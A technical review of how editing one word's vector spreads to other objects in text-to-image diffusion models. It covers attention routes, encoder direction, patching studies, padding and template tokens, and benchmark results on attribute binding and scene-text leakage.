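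In ordinary use, the pooled vector often matters little. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, replaced it with zeros in FLUX schnell. On 1,000 prompts of 77 tokens, the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match the text, fell only from 33.1 to 32.8. On 1,000 prompts of ten tokens, it fell from 30.1 to 29.0, and a score trained on human preferences fell from 6.2 to 4.5. In HiDream-Fast, removing the vector made no difference at either length. Several newer models no longer have a pooled vector.

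The pooled vector can still spread an edit in some models. "A bear and a bird" is a short prompt, and FLUX schnell still uses the pooled vector for short prompts. Even when removing the vector does little, shifting it in a particular direction can have a strong effect. When Starodubcev and colleagues shifted y by the difference between "long hair" and "short hair", the hair in the picture changed length. An edit that included the pooled vector could therefore affect both animals, even in a model that works almost as well without it.

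### From one part of the picture to another

Image locations also exchange information. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) explains that in a U-Net, convolutions combine nearby locations and self-attention connects distant ones. If a spot on the bird takes 5% of its self-attention mixture from the bear's region, and that region has become 3.95 units greyer, the spot becomes about 0.2 units greyer in a single step. This estimate ignores the value matrix and any change in the weights. The bird would turn visibly grey even if none of its locations gave any weight to the word "bear". At a strength of 5, the same calculation gives 0.02 units, which nobody would notice.

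*Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) measured this kind of attention directly. It used a segmentation network to mark the subjects in a picture, then generated the picture again from the same seed and recorded the attention between locations. Subjects received more from each other than from an equal area of background. With two subjects, the average response was 0.117 from a location on the other subject and 0.104 from a background location. With three subjects, the figures were 0.136 and 0.100. *Storybooth* (2025) shows a similar case, in which locations on a dog attend to locations on a cat. The problem got worse when several pictures in a story shared their self-attention to keep the characters consistent.

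These figures measure attention, not the effect of an edit. Testing the route would require editing "bear" while preventing the bird's region from attending to the bear's region, then checking whether the bird still changed.

### Joint attention keeps mixing the words

Joint attention updates the text vectors in every layer, so an edit to one of the text encoder's output vectors starts to affect the others in the first layer. There, the vector for "bird" takes in some of the edited vector for "bear", and it carries a trace of the edit from the second layer on. In this respect, an edit made after the text encoder resembles one made before it, because the image network keeps mixing the text vectors, as the encoder did.

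*Training-Free Text-Guided Color Editing with Multi-Modal Diffusion Transformer* (2025) divides the joint attention map into four parts: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. The text-to-text part lets information pass directly from "bear" to "bird". Information can also pass indirectly, through the bear's region of the unfinished picture.

Text and image also compete for the same attention weight. In the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3, one softmax covers 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025). An edit that raises the score of "bear" at a spot on the bird therefore takes weight from the surrounding feathers as well as from the other words. Of the text tokens, 77 come from CLIP and 256 from T5, so "bear" appears twice. Editing only one leaves the other encoding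 the original bear.

In image-editing models with joint attention, Zhang and colleagues found that the keys cluster around a shared vector. If each text key is k_b + Δk, the shared part k_b cancels when we compare the weights of two words:

a(p,i)/a(p,j) = exp[q(p)·(Δkᵢ − Δkⱼ)/√m]

A location's attention to "bear" and "bird" differs only because their keys differ. When the keys are similar, the location divides its attention more evenly between the two words.

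Still, a token that can influence another may do so only weakly. In *SliderEdit*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) gave an editing model prompts with several instructions, such as making a woman laugh and curling her hair. At each layer, they replaced the vectors for one instruction with the vector for padding. In their examples, that edit disappeared and the others remained. So most of an instruction's effect seems to stay with its own tokens, even in a network where every token can influence every other. But the evidence comes from selected pictures, and removing an instruction isn't the same as pushing its vector far beyond its normal range.

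### Which words can influence which

Information can travel both ways between words in T5, but only forwards in CLIP. It also travels only forwards in decoder-only language models, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains. For the prompt "a bear and a bird", an edit before the encoder has these effects:

| Encoder | Editing "bear" also changes | Editing "bird" also changes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | "and", the second "a", "bird", end marker, padding | End marker, padding |
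| T5 | Every other word | Every other word |
| Decoder-only language model | "and", the second "a", "bird", any template words at the end | Any template words at the end |

Baumann and colleagues encountered CLIP's limit when they made directions by subtracting one vector for "person" from another. This works for "an old person" and "a young person", because the adjective comes before the noun, but it can't work for "a person with glasses", because words after "person" don't change its vector. The one-way rule also gives earlier words more influence. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) points out that information about the first animal accumulates in all the later tokens, which makes a picture of two cats more likely when the prompt asks for a cat and a dog.

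Many image models from 2025 and 2026 have replaced CLIP and T5 with decoder-only language models. FLUX.2 Klein uses Qwen3, *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-OSS, and *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses the language part of Qwen3-VL. These are much larger than CLIP but, like CLIP and unlike T5, they let each token receive information only from earlier tokens. Qwen-Image puts a fixed instruction before the user's prompt and, as *i1* (2026) describes, discards the instruction's vectors after encoding. By then, the prompt's words have already received information from the instruction. Template words after the prompt can receive information from all of it, which may be why *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that they carry meaning.

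Image generators seem to match prompts less well when their text encoders read in only one direction. *DiT-Air* (2025) compared a one-way and a two-way version of CLIP that were about equally good at classifying and retrieving images. When each was used as an image generator's text encoder, the two-way version led to pictures that matched their prompts better. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Prompt Encoding* (2024) found that generators with decoder-only encoders handled adjective-noun pairs worse when the pairs came late in the prompt, while the performance of those with T5 stayed steady. In *i1*, the Qwen3-VL encoders did worse than T5Gemma, which reads text in both directions. All three results concern how well pictures match prompts, and none shows that two-way encoders cause less interference. They could cause more, since they let information pass between tokens in both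 directions.

Whether the encoder is one-way also matters less once joint attention begins, because text tokens in the image network attend to each other in both directions. In a model such as FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image, an edit to "bird" can therefore reach "bear" even if the encoder prevents "bear" from receiving anything from "bird".

Image networks differ in how much they need the encoder's mixing. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences that had the word at the same position, which removed almost all context from the rest of the prompt. A vision-language model then compared the resulting pictures with ones made from the original vectors. For Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, it judged the pictures from averaged vectors at least as good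 in 65% or more of the comparisons on most benchmarks. The figure was 4% for SDXL and 0.2% for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Missing context in the words may not fully explain the U-Nets' failure. The procedure also replaced the padding with vectors from an empty prompt, which removed information from CLIP's summary tokens, on which these models may depend. But CLIP can't be the whole explanation, because Spingarn and colleagues also found a difference between a transformer and a U-Net that used the same T5 encoder on a simple artificial task. The context-free version was at least as good in 68% of comparisons for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net.

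In SDXL, the context inside each text vector is a likely source of interference. But the transformers inside the image network can also relate the words to each other, so removing context from a text vector would not stop one word from influencing another's picture.

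## Patching experiments: what each token carries

The architecture allows an edit to "bear" to reach the bird by several routes, but how much it brings along depends partly on what each token's vector contains. Researchers can test this by patching, which means replacing chosen vectors with others and generating the picture again. Kaplan and colleagues encode a prompt to get the vectors h₁, …, h_N, and separately encode a sequence of nothing but padding to get p₁, …, p_N. To examine a set of tokens S, they give the image network

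t̃ᵢ = hᵢ if i is in S, and t̃ᵢ = pᵢ otherwise

The tokens outside S then contain nothing about the prompt. If S contains only "dog" from the prompt "a green dog", any green in the picture must come from the "dog" vector or from chance.

The team tested four generators. FLUX-schnell and FLUX-dev use T5 as their main text encoder, SDXL-Turbo uses CLIP, and SANA uses Gemma, a language model that reads only from left to right. The 1,053 prompts came from two standard benchmarks and had 4 to 20 words each. The team used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to assess what appeared in the pictures. The main results are for FLUX-schnell.

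### One or two tokens per word

For 89% of the words and fixed phrases, at least one token could produce the whole item by itself, and usually only one or two could. The token "lic" produces a pelican, for example, but "pe" and "an" don't. Among items with several tokens, 52% of the tokens could not produce the item alone.

Replacing all of those tokens with padding did little harm. Across 339 prompts, the share of pictures matching their prompts rose from 83.5% to 87.0%. Judging from the reported percentages, about 14 of the 56 failing prompts improved and about 2 of the other 283 got worse.

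A steering direction could therefore seem to have no effect only because someone added it to the token "pe" instead of "lic". In CLIP and Gemma, the useful token is usually the last one in the word. In T5 it can be anywhere in the word, but a linear classifier identified the redundant tokens with 83% accuracy without generating any pictures.

### How often one word carries another

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether words also carry information about each other. They made two kinds of picture for each item, one from the item's vectors in the full prompt and the other from the item encoded on its own. They counted a pair as showing information flow if a second item from the prompt appeared in the first kind of picture but not in the other. This happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 10.65%. The cases were split almost evenly between the two word orders, as expected from an encoder that reads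 in both directions.

The judge's mistakes make this rate uncertain. Three people checked 100 cases, and on the 50 from this test the judge had an accuracy of 0.810 and an F₁ score of 0.740. These scores imply that it correctly reported a second item in about 27% of the cases, correctly reported none in 54%, and was wrong in 19%. If half the mistakes were false alarms, the judge would report flow in 9.5/63.5, or 15%, of the pairs that had none. That is more than the 10.65% it reported overall, so the true rate could be close to zero. If all the mistakes were misses, it would catch only 27/46, or 59%, of the real cases, and the true rate would be about 18%. These limits are rough because so few cases were checked, but it still seems safe to conclude that most pairs show no flow.

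Some flow is also harmless. In "a portrait of an old man", the vector for "man" should produce someone old. After the team excluded pairs like this, which describe the same thing, the rate of unintended flow was 6.5% for FLUX-schnell and 3.1% for FLUX-dev.

SANA had a higher overall rate, 17.45%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemma's attention runs only forwards. Forward-only attention rules out flow from later words to earlier ones. If the SANA count covers both orders, as the FLUX count does, about half the pairs could not have shown any flow, and the rate among the rest would be about 35%. Forward-only attention alone doesn't explain such a high rate.

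### Green dogs and pool tables

In FLUX, the vector for "dog" taken from the prompt "a green dog" produces a dog that isn't green. The vector for "pool" from "a pool by a table" produces a pool table, but the one from "a pool by a chair" produces a swimming pool.

The difference probably arises because "table" changes which meaning of "pool" seems to fit, while a green dog is still the same kind of animal. The image network can also get the colour from the vector for "green". Spingarn and colleagues found that newer generators could still distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box" when given vectors that contained only each word's meaning and position. The networks must therefore have matched colours to objects themselves. This explains why the image network doesn't need the colour in the "dog" vector, but not why T5 leaves it out.

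The vector may also contain some information about the colour. Patching shows only what the image network draws from a vector, and the vector can contain more. For items that the network could not draw from any of their tokens, Kaplan and colleagues had T5's own decoder describe the vectors in words, and 67% of the descriptions were accurate, including one of a tuba.

The result also depends on the encoder. In SANA, the vector for "hat" from "a black baseball hat" did pick up information from "black baseball". So a direction that works on "dog" in FLUX may, in SANA, be applied to a vector that already contains information about colour.

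To study misreadings like the pool table, the team took 30 prompts from an earlier set of ambiguous prompts and used GPT-4o to write more. They kept only the prompts that people found unambiguous but the generator misread, which left 110. For example, given "bats fly around a baseball stadium", the generator drew baseball bats. In 93% of these prompts, the word's vector from the full prompt produced the wrong meaning, while its vector from a short phrase such as "bats fly" produced the right one. The text encoder had therefore introduced most of these errors before the image network ran. The set contains only failures about word meanings, so the 93% doesn't show how often ordinary prompts go wrong or where other kinds of error arise.

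The repair puts the vectors from the short phrase into the full prompt. The short phrase keeps the word's own modifiers, so the repair replaces the vectors for "standing zebra" with vectors for the same two words encoded without the bus station, which had turned the animal into a zebra crossing. This cut the share of misread prompts from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev and from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell. A rival method that confines attention to a box around each item reduced it only to 39% and 43%. Some remaining errors may arise because joint attention lets the other words influence the repaired vector again inside the image network.

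The same replacement can determine which of two reasonable meanings the model draws. When users specified whether "crane" meant the bird or the machine, for instance, the pictures matched their choice in 95% of cases. The replacement can also remove a stereotype. Given "a businesswoman on a runway", FLUX drew a fashion runway, but it drew an airport when the vector for "runway" was replaced with one encoded from that word alone.

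Nano-Banana is a closed model, so the team could not access its vectors and instead compared prompts that differed only in the misleading cue, such as a baseball stadium or a football stadium. The cue caused a misreading in 26% of the 110 prompts, and in 42% of those where it came before the ambiguous word. An encoder that reads forwards would produce this pattern, but the pictures alone are not enough to determine whether Nano-Banana has one.

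### Why single words reveal less in CLIP

In SDXL-Turbo, 55% of the items had no token that could produce them by itself, compared with 11% in FLUX. Many of the pictures were abstract or unrelated to the word. The end marker alone produced a picture that matched the whole prompt 62% of the time, not far below the 73% for the full set of vectors.

*Padding Tone* (2025), a study of padding tokens, found the same concentration in the end marker in two other CLIP-based generators. SDXL's CLIP score was 0.30 with only the end marker's vector kept and 0.34 with every vector in place. For Stable Diffusion 2, the scores were 0.31 and 0.33. This fits CLIP's training, in which the end marker's vector represents the whole text.

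CLIP reads only forwards, so information also builds up from token to token until the end marker. In *STEDiff* (2026), the two subjects overlap in the attention maps for "a man riding a bicycle and a woman walking a dog", but not in the maps for the separate halves of the sentence.

These results make patching hard to interpret for CLIP. Keeping only "skateboard" also replaces the prompt's end marker with one from an empty prompt, so a poor picture doesn't show that the word's vector is unimportant when the real end marker is present. Skierś and colleagues changed SDXL's pictures substantially by editing a single word's vector, which would be hard to explain if the end marker controlled everything.

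### Padding that fills up along the way

*Padding Tone* patches six generators at two points, using 500 prompts and ten seeds per prompt. The first method works like the one above, at the text encoder's output. The second replaces vectors before every attention block at every denoising step. It takes the padding vectors from a normal run and the word vectors from an empty one, so the padding keeps any information it has gathered inside the image network. The experiments showed three patterns.

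Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, whose text encoders stayed fixed while the image network trained, mostly do not use padding. Replacing it with padding from an empty prompt made little difference to the pictures.

Two generators whose text encoders were trained for image generation had learned to store information about the prompt in the padding. In one of them, LLaMA-UNet, the padding was more informative than the words. KID, which measures how far one collection of pictures is from another, was 0.48 between normal pictures and those made from the padding alone, but 7.37 between normal pictures and those made from the words alone. Most of the information was in the padding closest to the prompt. As the researchers gradually removed the changes this training had made to the encoder, fewer padding tokens carried information, which is good evidence that the training had put it there.

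FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 showed a third pattern, in which the padding carried almost no information at the encoder's output, but joint attention added information to it during denoising. The table gives the second method's results on FLUX, with similarity measured by CLIP.

| Vectors taken from the normal run | Similarity to the normal picture | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Words and padding | 1.00 | 0.33 |
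| Words only | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Padding only | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Images made from the words alone matched the prompt as well as images made from all the tokens, so the padding mostly added visual detail. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cosy-looking picture that didn't fit the prompt well. An edit to "bear" in FLUX could therefore pass into the padding after the first layer and affect the look of the whole scene, even if the padding contained no information about the edit at the start.

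### Ninety-two per cent of the attention

FLUX.2 wraps the prompt in fixed instructions. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* found that, across 553 short prompts, the tokens in these instructions received 92% of the attention from image locations to text, with the other 8% going to the prompt's own words.

The template gets most of the text attention partly because it has 33 tokens, while the prompt has only about eight. If every token received equal attention, the template would still get 33/41, or 80%, of the text attention. Most of the total attention goes to other parts of the image, with about 22% going to the template and 1.6% to the prompt. In Qwen-Image, the template's share of the text attention fell from 76% for short prompts to 29% for prompts of about 82 tokens, although each template token still received several times as much attention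 as each prompt token.

Much of the FLUX.2 template comes before the prompt. The text encoder is a language model in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so this part of the template has the same vectors for every prompt. The word "that" from the instructions received the most attention in a third of the measurements. Any information it carries about the scene must have reached it inside the image network.

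Experiments on Qwen-Image suggest how this happens. When the study replaced the template vectors with an average over 100 other prompts, the pictures usually kept the same object, with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals. So the template carries little information about the prompt at first. In a test where the model drew an apple, blocking the template's attention to the prompt's words left the apple largely intact, but blocking its attention to the image erased the apple within two layers. Information seems to pass from the words to the image in the first layer, and from the image to the template in the second.

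The study concludes that the template tokens maintain the object's identity, but another of its experiments limits that claim. Copying the template's internal vectors from a run for "a banana" into a run for "an apple" soon disrupted the apple, while copying the vectors for the prompt's words left it almost unchanged until nearly every layer had been replaced. Neither change produced a banana. The template therefore helps to sustain the object but cannot determine it alone. These experiments used a fast version of Qwen-Image with a single denoising step. For FLUX.2, the study reports the attention shares and an experiment that copied attention heads, which include the image's vectors as well as the text's.

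A high share of attention is weak evidence that a token is important. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the most attended token in each attention head of Stable Diffusion 3 at every step. Over 553 prompts, the match between picture and text changed by less than 0.001, whether they did this in one layer or three. The pictures changed about six times as much as when they blocked random tokens. The most attended tokens therefore affect how the picture looks but aren't needed for its general content. However, a score for the whole picture could miss a change to one subject's colour, which is the kind of change that matters for interference.

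### An edit to one shape's word that moves the shapes

Stronger evidence about editing comes from the small networks that Wang and colleagues trained to draw two shapes. With T5 as the encoder, hiding the words for the arrangement, such as "above", had little effect. Hiding the second shape's word cut the accuracy of the shapes, their colours and their arrangement by 50%, so the network was getting the arrangement from a noun.

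The researchers then split that noun's vector into a sum of parts:

V = V(second shape) + V(its colour) + V(first shape) + V(arrangement)

The second shape accounted for 37.5% of the variance, the arrangement for 12.1%, the first shape for 5.0% and the colour for 4.7%. So T5 does encode a little colour information in a noun's vector, even though an image generated from that noun alone may not show it. After the image network first processed the text vectors, the arrangement's share rose to 21.3%, which suggests that the network had learned during training to extract it from that vector.

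In the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", the researchers subtracted the part for "lower left" from the vector for "square" and added three times the part for "lower right". The shapes moved to match the new arrangement but kept their form and colour, even though the prompt still contained the words "lower left". The edit to one word's vector overrode the position given by other words, which is a clear case of cross-token interference.

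The same overlap explains why adding the filler word "the" before the second shape disrupted the T5 version. The extra word shifted the noun's vector partly along the directions for certain arrangements, and the pictures shifted the same way, towards the lower left. Arrangement accuracy fell from 81% to 50%. Adding a direction to change a shape's colour could also change the arrangement if that direction overlaps with an arrangement direction.

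A version with CLIP also read the arrangement mainly from the second noun but was much less sensitive to "the". Hiding its end marker slightly improved the results, whereas in SDXL the end marker holds most of the information about the prompt. An image network can evidently learn to use different parts of the same kind of encoding. The pattern was also less clear in PixArt-Sigma, a full-sized generator, where information about the arrangement in "A dog is on the left of a human" was mostly in the word for the relation, with some in the nouns. PixArt-Sigma produced the requested arrangements with any reliability for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects, which limits what this test can show.

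### Cutting and copying in FLUX.2

In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) asked how FLUX.2 uses a reference picture, for example when the instruction is "draw a chair in this color". Only the reference contains the colour, so if the chair has it, the model must have taken it from the reference. They used attention knockout, which stops one group of tokens from attending to another in every layer. They also copied text vectors from one edit into another that had the same instruction but a different reference. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the results.

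| Test | Colour | Style | A person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost when text cannot attend to the reference | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| Lost when the new image cannot attend to the reference | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Transferred by copying all text vectors | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Transferred by copying padding only | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Transferred by copying the instruction's words only | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

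Colour and style reach the new image mostly through the text tokens, and almost entirely through the padding tokens among them. A person's exact appearance goes directly from the reference image to the new one. Ge and colleagues confirmed the route through the text tokens by removing the reference image partway through the network, after those tokens had absorbed its colour or style. In their examples, the colour or style still appeared in the new image.

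Blocking attention and copying tokens can lead to different conclusions. Copying the words transferred the style in only 2.9% of cases, but blocking their attention to the reference destroyed it in 27.6%. Blocking only the padding's attention to the reference destroyed the style in 62.9% of cases, a lower rate than that at which copying the padding transferred it. The researchers suggest that information may take another route when its usual one is blocked. A knockout that changes little therefore doesn't prove that the blocked route was unused.

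The study shows that, for an edit to "bear", padding in FLUX.2 can carry a colour into the picture strongly enough to determine the result. It doesn't show that padding picks up a colour from an edited word, because the colours in these tests came from another image.

### Patching a word and editing one

Patching can show that a word's vector is enough to produce a particular object. If "pool" alone gives a pool table, its vector contains that meaning in a form the image network can use. But patching a single word can't show how editing it would affect the others. If only "bear" remains and padding replaces "bird", the picture has no bird, so the test can't show whether editing "bear" would turn the bird grey.

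F(x, y) is the picture made from a vector x for "bear" and a vector y for "bird". Patching produces F(e, p), where e is the bear's vector and p is padding. Interference depends on how the bird changes between F(e, y) and F(e + λd, y), when the bear's vector is edited. We can learn almost nothing about that change from F(e, p). Interference could therefore still be frequent even though 89% of pairs show no flow, because the edit can reach the bird through attention even if neither word's vector contains anything about the other.

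Patching also makes a much larger change than most edits. It replaces nearly every text vector at once, so the few that remain no longer share attention with the other words. After a small step along a direction, the words still share attention, and their shares may change only slightly.

The repair for misread words is closer to an ordinary edit because it changes one item and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. Kaplan and colleagues measured whether the bats became animals, but not whether the stadium also changed. Comparing the rest of those pictures before and after the repair would directly estimate interference, at least for large changes in meaning.

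To trace a smaller edit, researchers could combine the methods. They could add a direction to "bear" in the full prompt and then, before every attention block, reset "bird" to its values from the unedited run. If the bird looked normal again, the edit had reached it through the word "bird". If it stayed grey, they could reset the padding or template instead, and then block attention between the two animals' parts of the image. They would have to repeat each test at several edit strengths, because a route with no noticeable effect at strength 5 may dominate at 40.

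## Observed failures in released systems

Patching requires access to a generator's internal vectors, which companies often keep private, so outside testers can often only change the prompt and look at the pictures. This is enough to show that a word affects something it shouldn't, and well-chosen prompts can narrow down the reason.

### Golden fish and sealed letters

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, tested OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. They wrote prompts in which one word could play two roles and generated 12 pictures from each. For two of the three kinds of error, they also wrote nearly identical control prompts that should not cause the error.

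| Kind of error | Example | Unwanted result | Prompts | Rate | Rate in controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word becomes two objects | "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" | The animal and a baseball bat | 17 | 80.3% | No controls |
| One property goes to two objects | "A fish and a gold ingot" | A golden fish | 6 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| One object also alters another | "A seal is opening a letter" | A sealed letter | 10 | 92.5% | 6.6% |

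The paper bases the first rate on 216 pictures, but 17 prompts with 12 pictures each make 204. The counts for the individual prompts add up to 164, which is 80% of 204, so the rate seems right.

Some controls are more convincing than others. "A fish and an ingot" gave no golden fish in 12 pictures, while adding "gold" gave 12. The seal control, "a large water mammal is opening a letter", keeps the scene but removes the word "seal", and it reduced sealed letters from ten to one. "A zebra and a street" produced a zebra crossing ten times, and its control, "a zebra and a gravel street", never did. But gravel streets don't have crossings, so this doesn't show that the zebra was responsible. "A horse and a street" would have been a better control.

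In one case, the prompt "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both a crane (the bird) and a construction crane, although the word "crane" wasn't in the prompt. "A bird and a construction site" did not produce both.

Rassin and colleagues chose their prompts to provoke errors, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary prompts go wrong. The errors were rare when the prompt was more specific, such as "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium". They also seemed less common in Stable Diffusion, partly because it often ignored the prompt altogether. A low leakage rate can therefore be a sign of a weaker model, because a generator that leaves out the ingot may not make the fish golden either.

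### Overlapping nouns and swapped words

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, mapped where each word acts in the picture, using the public weights of Stable Diffusion 2.0. For word k, they enlarged the cross-attention weights F_k to the size of the picture and added them up over all attention heads, layers and denoising steps:

D_k(x, y) = Σ F_k(x, y)

They then kept the locations where the total was at least a set percentage of its maximum. At 40%, the regions for common objects matched hand-drawn outlines fairly well. The overlap was 65% of the area covered by either, compared with 20% for marking the whole picture.

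Prompts that named two similar things caused errors. "A giraffe and a zebra" produced one animal or the other, but not both. The attention maps of two nouns overlapped more when the nouns were related, and also when the picture was wrong. The overlap may be a result of the failure as well as a cause, because if the picture contains only one animal, both words can act only on that animal. Adding up the maps from all the attention heads may also hide useful differences. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead selects the heads that respond most to a given concept.

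Maps for adjectives spread even further, well beyond the nouns the adjectives modified. When Tang and colleagues fixed the layout and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed.

The technique for fixing the layout came from Hertz and colleagues, who had run into the problem when they swapped single words. Starting from a picture of a lemon cake made with the generator Imagen, they changed the prompt to other kinds of cake and kept the same random seed. The new pictures had hardly anything in common with the original structure. Hertz and colleagues then ran the old and new prompts side by side, and combined the attention weights M from the old prompt with the values V* from the new one:

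output = MV*

Reusing the original attention weights keeps each image location's share from each prompt position the same, while the swapped word supplies different content. This is why the cakes kept their layout. But reusing the weights at every denoising step could constrain the new object's shape too much. In one example, a car meant to replace a bicycle came out as a bicycle. Limiting the reuse to the early steps, when the layout forms, lets the new object's shape differ more from the original's.

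A new layout is a different fault from a golden fish, because the new cake need not take on a property that belongs to another object. The technique's success suggests that swapping a word disturbs the layout mainly by changing the attention weights. But fixing these weights doesn't confine a word's meaning, as the adjectives show, because the meaning can still spread through the values and the text encoder.

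### Attribute binding in 2026

Attribute binding means giving each object its own properties. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a set of 2,000 general prompts in English and Chinese. One vision-language model answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each picture, and a second gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The table shows both results for the prompts that involve attribute binding. The last column comes from *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), in which professional annotators rated the overall match between pictures and their prompts from 1 to 10.

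| Model | Checklist, binding prompts | Overall score, binding prompts | Annotators' rating, all kinds of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.97 | 8.75 | 8.96 |
| Nano-Banana-2 | 0.97 | 8.54 | 8.76 |
| Seedream-4.5 | 0.95 | 8.49 | 5.65 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.93 | 7.68 | Not listed |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.90 | 7.24 | 5.62 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.90 | 6.98 | 3.04 |
| GLM-Image | 0.87 | 5.94 | 2.69 |

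The checklist scores answers to individual questions, so a score of 0.97 doesn't mean that 97% of the pictures were right. It has almost 18,000 questions, about nine per prompt, and many are only about whether an object is present. If all questions counted equally, a score of 0.97 would mean about one wrong answer for every four pictures, and 0.87 would mean more than one per picture on average. The annotators also found much larger differences than the checklist scores show. They rated Qwen-Image-2512 far above the original Qwen-Image, although the two tie on the checklist.

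The automatic scores are better at ranking models than at judging single pictures. In tests on pairs of pictures, when the checklist scored one picture higher, people chose the same one 66% of the time. The checklist's ranking of 16 models had a correlation of 0.87 with people's ranking.

When prompted for a concrete sneaker beside a neon-orange yarn sneaker, GPT-Image-2 kept the materials apart, while GLM-Image and Z-Image-Turbo either coloured the concrete shoe orange or merged the two materials. When the prompt described five musicians, each with a different instrument, even GPT-Image-2 and Seedream-4.5 left instruments out or gave them to the wrong players. The best models of 2026 therefore handle two objects much better than the models of 2022 did, but still make mistakes when a prompt has many similar subjects.

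### Signs that change the scene

Modern generators can also write legible words on signs and labels, and the meaning of those words can affect the rest of the image. For example, a prompt may ask for a bus station with a large sign that reads "A brown leather suitcase by the door". The suitcase should appear only in the sign's text, but the generator may also draw one in the station.

In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 60 targets, such as a dog, a red jacket or heavy fog. They phrased each target in three ways and put each phrase, as writing, into two scenes that didn't otherwise mention the target, giving six pictures per target. A program covered up the writing, and a vision-language model then scored from 0 to 1 whether the target appeared in the rest of the picture. A target counted as leaked if any of its six pictures scored above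 0.5.

| Model | Requested words written correctly | Average leakage score | Targets leaked at least once in six pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 92% | 0.73 | 98% |
| Nano-Banana-2 | 94% | 0.67 | 98% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 56% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Qwen-Image | 57% | 0.54 | 92% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 74% | 0.38 | 78% |
| LongCat | 74% | 0.38 | 72% |

The last column looks worse than it would for a single picture because it takes the best of six. If the six pictures were independent, a 19% chance of leakage in each would give LongCat's 72%. The average scores are still high, especially for the two commercial models.

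When the same scenes contained a made-up word or neutral text, no leakage score rose above 0.5, so the scenes alone don't explain the leakage. Failure to write the words isn't the main cause either. In their clearest cases of leakage, the commercial models wrote the key words normally 92% of the time, though the four open models misspelled or omitted many of these words. Two of the researchers checked all 1,440 pictures from the open models. They confirmed 97% of the leaks that the automatic judge had reported and found that it had missed 18% of the real ones.

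Objects and overall appearance leaked more easily than exact numbers. On average across the models, 93% of the targets that only required an object to be present leaked at least once, compared with 78% of those that required a certain number of objects. When the prompt asked for the targets directly, the four open models succeeded 97% of the time, though counting again had the lowest rate, at 81%.

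Some of these cases may not count as semantic leakage. One prompt asks for a documentary shot with a subtitle about a drone above a mountain landscape, and a human illustrator might well draw the drone. Some of the written phrases are themselves instructions, such as "create a dog". A generator that acts on them fails to separate the words meant as instructions from the rest, which may have little to do with accidental mixing between tokens.

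In *T2LSC-Bench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates with a stricter definition, which counted only details that could not be explained by the subject itself. They put short labels on 50 familiar subjects. Leakage occurred in 1.2% of pictures when the label suited the subject and in 18.1% when it conflicted. For example, some models added food to pictures of a first-aid box labelled "SNACK BOX". The rate for conflicting labels was almost the same, 18.2%, among pictures with perfect lettering.

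Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which Google also calls Nano Banana 2, leaked in 13.0% of the pictures with conflicting labels, GPT-Image-1.5 in 14.0% and Qwen-Image-2.0 in 15.8%. Gemini's rate in the other test was 98%, which shows how much the result depends on the wording, the number of tries and the definition of a leak.

People who checked 420 of the pictures rejected a sixth of the leaks the automatic judge had reported, but found leaks in 3% of the pictures it had passed. If those error rates hold for the conflicting labels, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and the true rate is still about 18%.

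### What comparing prompts can narrow down

Several causes could produce the same picture of a golden fish beside a gold ingot. The text encoder may have mixed "gold" into its description of the fish, or failed to record which object was gold. DALL-E 2's developers suspected the latter, according to Rassin and colleagues. The image network may instead have given the word "gold" too much influence over the part of the picture showing the fish. Or the training data may have contained so many goldfish that the model tends to draw one when "fish" and "gold" appear together.

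An example from Liang and colleagues shows how easily these causes can be confused. Their prompt specified a white tennis ball, but GPT-Image-2 drew a yellow-green one. They attribute this to the model's strong association of tennis balls with yellow-green. But the prompt also specified visible "yellow felt fibers", so the colour could have come from that phrase. Removing the phrase would test for the association, and changing "yellow" to "blue" would test whether the colour given for the fibres spreads to the whole ball.

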